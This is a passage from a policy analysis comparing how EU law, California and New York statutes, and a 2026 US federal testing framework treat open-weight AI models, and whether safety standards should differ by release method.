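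The provider must also not monetise access to the model. Under the guidelines, this rules out charging for the model or offering it only on a website that shows paid advertisements. It also rules out collecting users' personal data, unless the provider uses the data strictly for security and makes no commercial gain from it. A developer can therefore verify users' identities before a download, but it would lose the exemption if it used their email addresses for marketing.

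AI2's Olmo 3 should pass these tests because it has a permissive licence, Apache 2.0, and its training run was far below the systemic-risk threshold. AI2 would then need a copyright policy and a training-data summary, but not a European representative, even though it is based in Seattle.

Kimi K3 probably fails the test because Moonshot requires larger companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement, and the guidelines specifically rule out separate licences for particular commercial uses. Meta's Llama licences have a similar problem, since they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Both releases are still legal if they fail, but the developer has to produce the same documentation as other providers and, if it is outside the EU, appoint a representative. These obligations apply to a model with systemic risk whatever its licence.

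A start-up that gives away its weights and sells support can keep the exemption, as long as customers can use the model fully without paying. It can also sell a premium version with more features, but it loses the exemption if users have to buy support to get the model. Amazon's paid hosting of Ergo on Bedrock would not by itself disqualify Ergo, because people can also download the weights from Hugging Face.

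The guidelines are less clear about security fixes. Paid support counts as monetisation when it is inseparable from the model or its security and the model would not work without it, but the guidelines allow optional paid update systems. A company that gave fixes only to subscribers, while the flawed model kept running for everyone else, would fall between these two cases.

### Modified versions

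Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the larger Apertus model, a third is about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, which is twice the estimated training compute of Olmo 3 and far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

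A company that passes this test has to provide documents only for its own changes, unless the model has systemic risk. But under the guidelines, the assessment of that risk includes the compute used to train the starting weights. If a company took Apertus and trained it with another 3.3 × 10^24 operations, the total would just exceed 10^25, and the company would have to notify the Commission.

The compute test works better for harmless fine-tuning than for deliberate misuse. Someone who strips a model's refusals would probably not use enough compute to become a provider under the one-third test. The Commission argues that those who make large modifications should be responsible partly because the original provider cannot foresee what they will do. This implies that the original provider of a systemic-risk model should foresee small changes, including the removal of refusals.

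### Open weights in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice is a voluntary document that providers can follow to show they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), applies only to systemic-risk models and addresses open weights more precisely than NIST's drafts did.

The Code requires safeguards that suit the way the provider releases the model and that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. Its examples include filtering the training data, filtering requests, withholding the weights at first, and giving safety tools to other companies, but providers do not have to use every measure. Evaluators must try to draw out dangerous abilities at least as effectively as the relevant attackers could. For an open-weight model, this suggests worst-case fine-tuning like that done by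 OpenAI before it released gpt-oss.

The security rules require a provider to protect a model's weights only until it makes them available for download or securely deletes them. A provider also has no security duties for a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. Closed developers benefit from this exemption too, and each more capable open release extends it to more models.

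Monitoring was the largest remaining problem in NIST's revised draft. Samwald and colleagues require monitoring after release, but they offer a choice of methods, many of which work without access to users' requests:

- collecting feedback and incident reports from users
- paying people who find flaws
- watching software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for signs of misuse
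- supporting outside research on the model

Under the Code, a provider has to monitor the model inside a product only if it offers that product itself. Amazon would therefore have to monitor its own products that contain a systemic-risk model, but could use other, less informative methods for downloaded copies. Deadlines for reporting incidents start when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. The provider does not have to supply information it cannot have, and it can state which details it lacks.

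The Code also requires providers to give independent evaluators free access to the model. Publishing the weights is one accepted way to do this. Evaluators should also get the version with the fewest safeguards, if one exists, so a provider may need to share more than its public release.

Recall is harder to reconcile with open release. If a provider finds that a model's risks have become unacceptable, it must take steps that may include withdrawing or recalling the model. The Commission can also request a recall. For AI systems, the Act defines a recall as a measure aimed at getting the system returned or disabled. An open-weight provider might argue that it had met a similar standard for models by deleting its own files, asking hosts to do the same and warning users, but the risk would remain in private copies.

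The more practical protection applies before release. Providers must include a safety margin for later improvements in capability and for the failure of safeguards. An open-weight provider presumably needs a larger margin, but the Code does not state how much larger.

### Smaller firms and copyright

The safety chapter gives smaller companies limited relief. They can put less detail in their reports to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these rules, and assign oversight to one board member instead of a committee. They can also ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations. If a provider of any size searches early for qualified evaluators and finds none, it can proceed without them, but must take the extra uncertainty into account.

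This relief reduces administrative work more than testing. It also depends on the size of the whole organisation. EU rules generally define small and medium-sized enterprises as having fewer than 250 staff, so a large university would not qualify even if its AI team had only ten people.

A provider may save more by showing that its model is similar to, or safer than, an earlier one with acceptable risks, because it can then skip outside evaluation of those risks. Another developer may have made the earlier model, but the provider needs its weights and enough other information to assess it fully. Thoroughly documented open models could therefore reduce testing costs for others, though most weight-only releases probably disclose too little for this.

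The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) applies to ordinary models too. It asks most providers to forbid users from infringing copyright. Providers of open-source models can instead put a warning in the documentation, since a ban might conflict with the licence. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, an earlier draft exempted open-source providers entirely. The chapter also requires that proportionate measures take account of a provider's size.

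All providers that sign the copyright chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must use appropriate technical safeguards to stop their models from unlawfully reproducing protected training text. Communia (2025), an association that promotes the public domain, notes that the final version no longer has a measure aimed directly at memorisation. A closed provider can therefore put a filter on its service without changing the model, but an open provider needs a safeguard that remains in the downloaded file. The Apertus team, for example, changed its training method to reduce memorisation.

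The Code's remaining chapter covers transparency. It leaves out open-source models without systemic risk, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains.

### Signatures, enforcement and amendments

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 organisations that had signed the whole Code by September 2026. They included Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and IBM, all of which have published model weights, and smaller developers such as Pleias. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta declined to sign in 2025, and Meta was still absent from the list in September 2026. Moonshot, Z.AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and AI2 were also absent.

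Developers that do not sign the Code have the same legal duties as those that do. They have to show compliance in another way, for example by comparing their own measures with the Code, and may get more requests for information. The voluntary Code therefore puts some pressure on open developers, although those with ordinary open-source models have little to explain.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, request safety measures and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer like AI2, the maximum fine would be €15 million, more than five times the estimated cost of renting computers to train Olmo 3. But the Commission has promised to act proportionately and to give particular consideration to providers releasing their first systemic-risk model.

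Providers have extra time, until August 2027, to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and need not retrain them where that is impossible or disproportionately difficult. DeepSeek-R1 qualifies for this extension, but OpenAI's gpt-oss, released on 5 August 2025, does not.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The package left Article 53's four duties and its open-source exception in place.

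### California's SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed stronger duties than the state has now. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut a model down.

An early version defined a shutdown as covering all copies and modified versions. Open-source developers objected that they could not switch off a model on someone else's computer. Legislators then limited the duty to copies the developer controlled. This fixed the wording but left the objection to liability unresolved, because developers still had to take reasonable care to prevent harm from modified versions, unless someone had fine-tuned the model with a very large amount of compute. Supporters could reply that such harm is foreseeable when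 refusals are so easy to remove.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, according to Mondaq's *New York Advances Frontier AI Bill*. In his veto message, he criticised the bill for focusing on the largest and most expensive models, regardless of where people used them. The veto therefore did not settle whether an open developer should be responsible for modified copies.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

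California passed SB 53 a year later, replacing the shutdown requirement with duties to publish and report information. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendment brought the act close to California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Federal legislation could override both laws.

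The comparison below takes the California text from *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, and the New York text from the New York State Senate.

| Subject | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates | Same |
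| University exemption | None | Accredited New York colleges and universities, for academic research |
| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
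| Registration | None | Large developers file a disclosure statement every two years and share the regulator's costs |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The starting date for New York comes from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Publishing weights counts as deployment under both laws, because they define deployment to include making a model available for copying or modification. Before release, every frontier developer must publish a short report with basic facts such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. An ordinary model card is enough. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

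Most open developers are well below the compute threshold. Apertus, for example, would need about 15 times as much training compute to reach it. Even a small company that crossed it would face no civil penalty for failing to report an incident, because those penalties apply only to large developers. Its employees could still sue under California's whistleblower rules.

Universities have less protection than the table might suggest. A Californian university has no exemption from SB 53, and New York's exemption does not cover universities elsewhere. But universities also need less protection, because very few could train a model with 10^26 operations. Some still opposed the RAISE Act. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) reported that technology companies and academic institutions spent roughly $17,000 to $25,000 on advertisements against it.

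The revenue test may help open developers in particular. New York's earlier version classed developers as large based on their spending on training compute, but the amendment uses revenue instead, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. A start-up that spends $200 million on a model, gives it away and earns little would have counted as large under the earlier definition, but not now. A closed developer with the same model and high sales would have all the duties. The test measures ability to pay, so a low-revenue company could publish a dangerous model without having all of those duties.

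California's legislature acknowledged this possibility in SB 53, which includes a finding that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and require more legislation. Before passing the bill, legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers it covers, according to the California State Assembly. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consult the open-source community, among others.

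### Duties after release

The two state laws mainly require a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover topics such as risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and incidents. Its security provisions concern unreleased weights, so they avoid the problem with theft in NIST's first draft. Neither law requires a developer to monitor every user, shut down downloaded copies or recall a model.

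Guidance written for closed developers can still become binding through these frameworks. A large developer must describe how it incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. It can explain that a practice does not suit an open release and describe an alternative. But if it copies a closed developer's promise to monitor all use or withdraw an unsafe model, it faces a penalty when it breaks that promise. If Amazon trained Ergo with enough compute to be covered, for instance, its framework would need to distinguish Bedrock from downloads.

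Incident reporting also depends on release method, which the drafters may not have intended. If someone steals closed weights and the theft leads to a single injury, the developer must report it. If someone lawfully downloads an open model, modifies it and injures one person, the modification was presumably authorised, so the developer would have to report the incident only if it fell into another category. One such category covers catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Smaller attacks with open models could therefore go unreported, even when the developer knows about them.

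Both laws use a form of marginal risk, but with an unusual baseline. They exclude dangers from information that is already publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than an AI model. An open developer could therefore rely on the exclusion by showing that a search engine returns similar information, but not by showing that an earlier open-weight model gives the same dangerous answer. Otherwise, each release in a series could be excused because it adds little to the last.

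New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. A closed developer could try to block New York users, but an open developer cannot control where people run its model. This scope is the closest the law comes to a requirement that assumes developers control their models after release. The practical burden is modest because the duties mainly involve disclosure.

Neither law makes hosting companies responsible. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only host, use or build on models developed by others are not frontier developers. The companies that offer Kimi K3 through OpenRouter therefore have no duties for that model under the RAISE Act, although they can see requests that Moonshot cannot.

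### Commercial activity in two other European laws

Two EU laws from 2024 treat open-source software differently depending on whether someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity, rather than using a training-compute threshold. They are the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, and the revised Product Liability Directive.

The Cyber Resilience Act places its full duties on manufacturers, including companies that monetise open-source products. It places lighter duties on open-source software stewards, typically software foundations, which provide sustained support for open-source products intended for commercial use but are not their manufacturers. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report certain vulnerabilities and incidents, but they do not face fines under the Act. Reporting duties began in September 2026,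 and most other requirements begin in December 2027.

The steward category suits organisations that maintain software without controlling its users. How it applies to model weights is less certain, because the Act defines software as computer code and a weights file consists mostly of numbers. The program that runs the model is more clearly covered. A non-profit that publishes both might be a steward, a manufacturer or outside the Act, depending on how it supports and funds them.

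The Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for injury, property damage and some loss of data without proving negligence. They still have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. The directive covers products, including software and AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, the injured person can claim against that company but not against the volunteer or non-profit that supplied the component.

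Commercial open-source suppliers do not have this exemption and may be liable for failing to provide a safety update that was within their control. But the directive's recitals say that this liability should not apply when the owner fails to install an update the manufacturer supplied. An open-weight developer can supply an update by publishing a corrected model, without having to replace the copies on users' computers.

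## Why did the White House leave open-weight models out of federal testing in 2026?

The White House has not published its reasons or the testing framework. Officials' remarks and press reports suggest that it wanted American companies to publish more open-weight models. The open models of the time also trailed the best closed ones at hacking, the ability the tests measure. NIST's drafts had suited closed developers better, but the testing programme burdened only closed developers. It also left open developers without a government test before they release a model's weights, which they cannot undo.

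### The June order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The agencies also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, determines which models qualify.

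The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it
- help choose those partners, who use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

The order does not distinguish between open and closed models. It rules out any mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of a model. The framework later introduced the exemption for open models.

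Testing before release suits open models at least as well as closed ones, because the developer of an open model can do little about problems found after the weights are public.

### The framework shown to companies on 4 August

Officials finished the framework by 3 August and went through it with staff from leading AI companies the next day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two terms. During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's employees have limited use of it. The framework also states that it does not restrict open models after release.

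News reports differed on whether the exemption covered only American open models. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, described an exemption for open models made by US companies. According to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, officials had told American companies that their Chinese rivals' open models would also be exempt from the tests. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three people who said the policy would not apply to open models, without limiting this to American ones.

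These accounts are compatible because, if a covered model has to be closed, the framework excludes every open model, wherever it comes from. The exemption also helps Chinese developers less than Bloomberg's headline might suggest, because a voluntary American programme could not have made Moonshot hand over Kimi K3. Once the weights were public, CAISI could test K3 without Moonshot's cooperation.

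The exemption probably changed little in August. K3 had trailed the leading American closed models by a wide margin in July's government tests, so it was unlikely to qualify as state-of-the-art. Some large American companies may also have been below the threshold. Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but thought SpaceX and Meta might not have to take part. A university model like Apertus would have been further below the threshold.

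The exclusion would matter more if an open model caught up with closed models. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that administration officials told companies they were considering whether to include open models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, also says that open models might face review after a breakthrough in their capabilities.

The reports also do not explain whether a model would count as closed under the definition while its developer offers it only through an API, before publishing the weights.

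### Why open models may have escaped

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, gave the clearest official hint. At a conference in Las Vegas, he said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, which he thought had a "tremendous role", The Straits Times reported. He also warned that a regulatory regime would be out of date within 48 hours. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested the exemption might be a sign that the administration wanted more homegrown open models after the attention paid to Chinese ones.

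Some officials had considered restricting open weights, so the outcome was not certain in advance. Companies that opposed restrictions had good access to the government. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, met Trump and two cabinet members the week before the framework meeting, according to Mitchell. Nvidia and other companies had also just published an open letter on the subject. The timing is consistent with successful lobbying but does not prove it, and officials had already been working on the framework for two months.

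### The open-weights letter

Microsoft's letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argued that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training one from scratch or paying frontier prices for every task. Its signatories expected more competition to lower costs, and customers to depend less on any single supplier.

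On security, they argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that many outside researchers can find and fix flaws in an open model. They pointed out that closed models can also be stolen or misused, or fail in ways outsiders cannot see. If a country relies on only a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure.

The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". A developer loses control of its model once it releases the weights, and modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". The signatories offered no way to restore that control. They asked policymakers to expand access to computing, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They did not ask for an exemption from voluntary testing, and they listed rigorous evaluation and red teaming among the benefits of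 openness.

They also defended distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, as a normal technique. They accepted that unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models were a legitimate concern, and they wanted targeted laws and contracts to address it.

The list of signatories grew quickly. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* counted 25 at launch, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among them. OpenAI and Google signed within days. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counted 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft reported more than 270 a day later.

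Many of these companies profit when others use open models. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* argued that Nvidia benefits from having many small builders, since they need chips everywhere, and that Meta's open models undercut closed rivals without hurting its advertising business. Together AI and Fireworks AI sell access to models that other companies have published. Customers such as the delivery company DoorDash, which also signed, gain from lower prices. OpenAI's position is more awkward, because it has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of breaching OpenAI's terms by distilling its models.

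The non-profits EleutherAI and Mozilla signed, but no university did. The list of signatories is therefore better evidence of what AI companies and their customers want than of what small research groups need.

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban. Quartz (2026) quoted him as calling open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He proposed three policies instead, as listed in Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026):

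- tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to authoritarian governments
- action against industrial-scale distillation
- mandatory safety testing of sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed

Amodei agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customer control, but disagreed that open weights necessarily make AI safer or favour defenders. In his statement on Anthropic's website, he worried, for example, that a capable model might quickly help someone turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while defending against it would take years. He wanted rigorous pre-release tests to settle such questions.

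The federal framework would not have settled this question even if it had covered open models. The June order's tests measure cyber capabilities, so a model that is poor at hacking but dangerous in biology could fall below the threshold.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells access to closed models, competes with cheaper open ones and may soon sell shares to the public. Hindustan Times argued that Amodei's remedies favour companies that already own a lot of computing power. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a Trump adviser, has warned that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which rules meant to improve safety protect the largest companies from competition.

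Mandatory tests would also apply to Anthropic's models, but large companies that already test extensively would bear the smallest relative cost. This is a reason to examine who would pay for the tests and where the threshold would be, but it does not rebut Amodei's point about biology. The Next Web notes that he has argued for years that developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights, so he did not adopt this view for the July dispute.

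### What open developers gain

An open developer avoids a wait of up to 30 days, the security requirements and the limits on its staff. In early December, the leading closed models were about three months ahead of the best open model in public releases. If the review delayed each leading closed model by the full 30 days, it would also cut that lead by about a third.

Open developers also avoid the pressure to take part in a nominally voluntary review. Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping it would be risky, particularly if someone later raised safety concerns, and OpenAI delayed its newest models while officials finished the framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the arrangement was a "de facto licensing regime."

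### What the exemption denies them

The greatest loss for open developers is access to the NSA's tests before release. The NSA could find something a developer's own staff missed, while there is still time to withhold the weights. Its tests could also save the developer the expense of advanced cyber testing. But the framework is for models with leading capabilities, so most small developers would not have received this help anyway.

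Open developers may also lose customers. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) reported a fear that buyers would prefer closed models they saw as "government-approved". A bank, for example, might reasonably favour a supplier whose model federal officials had examined. Companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

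So far there is little sign that the exemption has driven customers away from open models. Among the enterprises in Databricks' index, the open-weight share of tokens roughly quadrupled between July and November, though it might have risen even faster without the exemption.

According to press accounts, the review also doesn't come with a public certificate. The tests are classified, and the June order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". A customer might learn that a company had submitted its model but not how the model performed. In a negligence case, a closed developer could still cite its participation as evidence of care, while an open developer would need to rely on other tests.

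CAISI could in principle publish results for open models, as it did with the UK's AISI for Kimi K3 in July. But by November it had stopped publishing its research, according to *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU.*, an Associated Press report in El Comercio. The centre, which the administration has renamed to refer to "superintelligence", had no permanent leader and an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

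American open developers may be able to have AISI test their models instead. In October, the administration dropped its request that companies not give AISI new models before release, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. AISI would still have to agree to test the open models, and it presumably gives priority to the most capable models.

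### Changes since August

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There is no public sign that the White House has since extended it to open models.

A newer agreement does reach some companies that publish weights. On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies signed a one-page voluntary accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), from a law firm, lists its four commitments:

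- controls that monitor models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks those controls and fixes problems
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work

The signatories of the AI accord are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. After a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

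As Crowell & Moring describes it, the accord applies to companies and has no exemption for open weights, so it raises the same monitoring problem as NIST's drafts. A careful auditor would have to limit the monitoring commitment to the copies that a company such as Nvidia controls. The accord does not bind small developers, but if officials later used it as a model for everyone, a university laboratory would also have to find a substitute for the board committee and money to pay the auditor.

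### The bills in Congress

Congress has considered helping American open models more directly. Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act (H.R. 10152) on 27 August. It passed a House subcommittee on 1 September and went to the full Energy and Commerce Committee. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would identify what prevents people from adopting American open models, work with companies and start-ups, and develop policies to help the models compete, according to his office's *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026).

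The department would also assess models from foreign adversaries for risks such as censorship, weak safeguards and help with weapons. It would publish its findings and compare those models with American open ones on adoption, cost, capabilities and performance. This could give American open developers some of the public test results they now lack, though the bill does not list safeguards among the comparisons. Only open models from US persons can be "qualified" under the bill, so the Swiss developers of Apertus would not benefit. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused the sponsors of double standards for promoting American open models while publicising the risks of foreign ones.

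The bill reflects concern in Congress about how many American companies use Chinese open models. In July, the chairmen of two House committees wrote to DoorDash as part of a joint investigation into the security risks of these models. They acknowledged that companies choose them for their capabilities, price and flexibility, and to avoid relying on a few proprietary suppliers (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). A committee aide quoted on Slashdot said the investigation would also consider whether the United States has a good enough open-weight strategy. If it doesn't, discouraging Chinese models would push some companies towards more expensive closed ones.

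In June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a broader bill for comment, the draft Great American AI Act. It would establish CAISI in law and authorise $100 million a year for three years, ten times its current budget, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The bill would also require large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. It would bar states from regulating the development of frontier models, which would threaten parts of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

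Most of the draft's help for "open source" is for ordinary software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the government would give security grants to maintainers of widely used open-source programs, and that AI companies would have to give those maintainers access to advanced models that find and fix flaws. A volunteer who maintains an encryption library could benefit, but a non-profit that publishes model weights would qualify only if it also maintained such software. A better-funded CAISI would probably help open-weight developers more, by producing guidance and evaluations they could use.

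In July, Trahan and Obernolte introduced one part of the draft as a separate bill, which would require independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is now rewriting their FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte. The new version would expand incident reporting and override only state laws that are less strict.

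Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January. Bills not passed by then expire, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Evans's bill loses the advantage of a Republican majority, and Trahan's party will control the agenda. Lau and colleagues also describe a proposal from Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, to let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. That power would be useful for an open-weight model only before release, when the August framework exempts open models from testing.

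## Should one standard cover every developer, or should standards depend on how a model is released?

The August exemption is one of five ways to treat open release. A standard can require the same practices from every developer, or require the same outcomes and let developers choose how to achieve them. It can also set separate practices for each release method, exempt open release, or impose stricter conditions on open release once a model is dangerous enough. Requiring the same practices is the hardest option to defend, because open developers cannot carry out some of them. Requiring the same outcomes and setting separate practices are more compatible than their supporters' comments suggest. The hardest disagreement to resolve is over models so capable that an open developer cannot keep the risk as low as a closed developer could.

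Amazon's Ergo, which people can use through Bedrock or download, shows what each answer would mean for one practice, monitoring for misuse.

| Answer | What Amazon would have to do |
|---|---|
| Identical practices | Monitor all use of Ergo, which is impossible for downloaded copies |
| Identical outcomes | Keep misuse below the same limit as a closed developer, by any method that works |
| Separate practices | Monitor requests on Bedrock, and collect reports and watch public sites for misuse of downloaded copies |
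| Exemption | Nothing for downloaded copies |
| Stricter conditions above a danger threshold | Nothing extra if Ergo is below the threshold; otherwise, show before publishing the weights that the risk is acceptable without monitoring |

### Identical practices and unequal burdens

Compliance with a single list of practices would be easy to audit. A bank could check Amazon and a start-up against the same list, and no developer could reduce its duties by changing how it released a model. A cyberattack also does the same harm to its victim whether the attacker used a model through an API or downloaded it.

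Few people defend in full the position that one standard should cover every developer. Jung complained that NIST's first draft applied the same practices to open and closed developers, but the draft let developers substitute alternatives. The White House accord of September 2026 comes closer to a single standard, since its monitoring commitment has no exception for open weights. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants open and closed developers treated identically on one practice, mandatory safety testing, which open developers can do before release.

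A rule that never mentions release methods can still burden open developers more, as Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, argue. They give three examples:

- **Liability for later use:** if developers must pay for harm done with modified versions of their models, open developers take on a risk they cannot control. Closed developers have enough control that some already protect their customers against copyright claims.
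- **Watermarks:** a company can mark everything its own service generates, but users can remove the mark from a downloaded model's output.
- **Liability for training data:** a developer that publishes its data gives potential claimants evidence against it. Another developer could use the same data, say nothing and face less risk.

The last example concerns open data, so it affects AI2 but not an open-weight company that keeps its data secret. Bommasani and colleagues also point out that open developers are more likely to lack money than the largest AI companies. That disadvantage comes from being small, so it does not apply to Amazon.

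A rule can be fair even if it burdens some developers more than others. A weight limit on a bridge affects lorries more than cars because lorries do more damage. The argument therefore depends on Bommasani and colleagues' further claim that the rules they criticise would do little to reduce risk. This claim is convincing for watermarks, since even a diligent open developer would fail to keep users from removing them. It is less convincing for liability, because the threat of a lawsuit might lead a developer to filter its training data or withhold a dangerous model.

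Neutral rules can also burden closed developers more. Closed developers have to protect their weights for as long as they keep them secret, and giving outside researchers access is harder for them than for a developer that has already published everything.

### Identical outcomes by different means

The AI Alliance asked NIST for neutral frameworks that leave each task to whoever can do it best. For example, it wanted NIST to accept any transparency method that achieves the same objective. The EU's Code of Practice already offers a similar choice of methods for monitoring.

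Such a standard can outlast the techniques available when it is written. If researchers find a way to make safety training survive fine-tuning, open developers can use it without waiting for a new edition. A small developer can also choose a cheap method if it works as well as an expensive one.

The approach needs a way to tell whether two developers have achieved the same outcome, but measures of misuse risk are poor. Abbate and Lekas, who summarised SIIA's comments on the draft, wanted NIST to label any recommendation that depends on future research as "aspirational". The AI Alliance asked NIST to support research on safety protocols instead of assuming that developers could already apply them. Without good measures, auditors are likely to check for familiar practices, most of which come from closed developers.

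Letting developers choose how to meet a standard helps only if some available method works. If a standard required developers to detect most serious misuse within a week, a closed developer might manage this with automated monitoring, but an open developer would have no way to do it for copies people run privately. The standard would effectively ban publishing the weights of a dangerous model, even though it doesn't mention weights.

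### Separate practices for each release method

A university laboratory that plans to publish weights might prefer a short list of practices written for that purpose. The laboratory would not have to work out which of NIST's practices it could ignore, or persuade an auditor that an alternative was good enough. ITIF, SIIA and Jung all wanted some version of this.

Release methods do not divide neatly into open and closed. Bommasani and colleagues describe seven levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use to those with public weights, data and code. Ergo would need both lists at once, and Kimi K3 would have moved from one list to the other eleven days after its launch. Separate documents could also become inconsistent if NIST revised one but not the other.

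### How far NIST's critics disagreed

Stating a standard's goals separately from the means of reaching them would resolve most of the conflict between the AI Alliance's request for neutral recommendations and ITIF's and SIIA's requests for tailored ones. Developers would share the same goals but could use different practices to meet them. The AI Alliance itself took this approach when it went through NIST's seven objectives and suggested changes to suit open developers, such as feedback channels and bug bounties in place of central monitoring.

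The other critics were also flexible. Jung preferred two documents but would have accepted one that marked which practices applied to whom. ITIF asked only for guidelines that recognised the challenges and opportunities of each type of model. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which Jung wanted NIST to follow, recommends managing the risks of both open and closed models, though possibly with different measures. A single document with common goals and a separate column of methods for each type of release would satisfy most of these requests.

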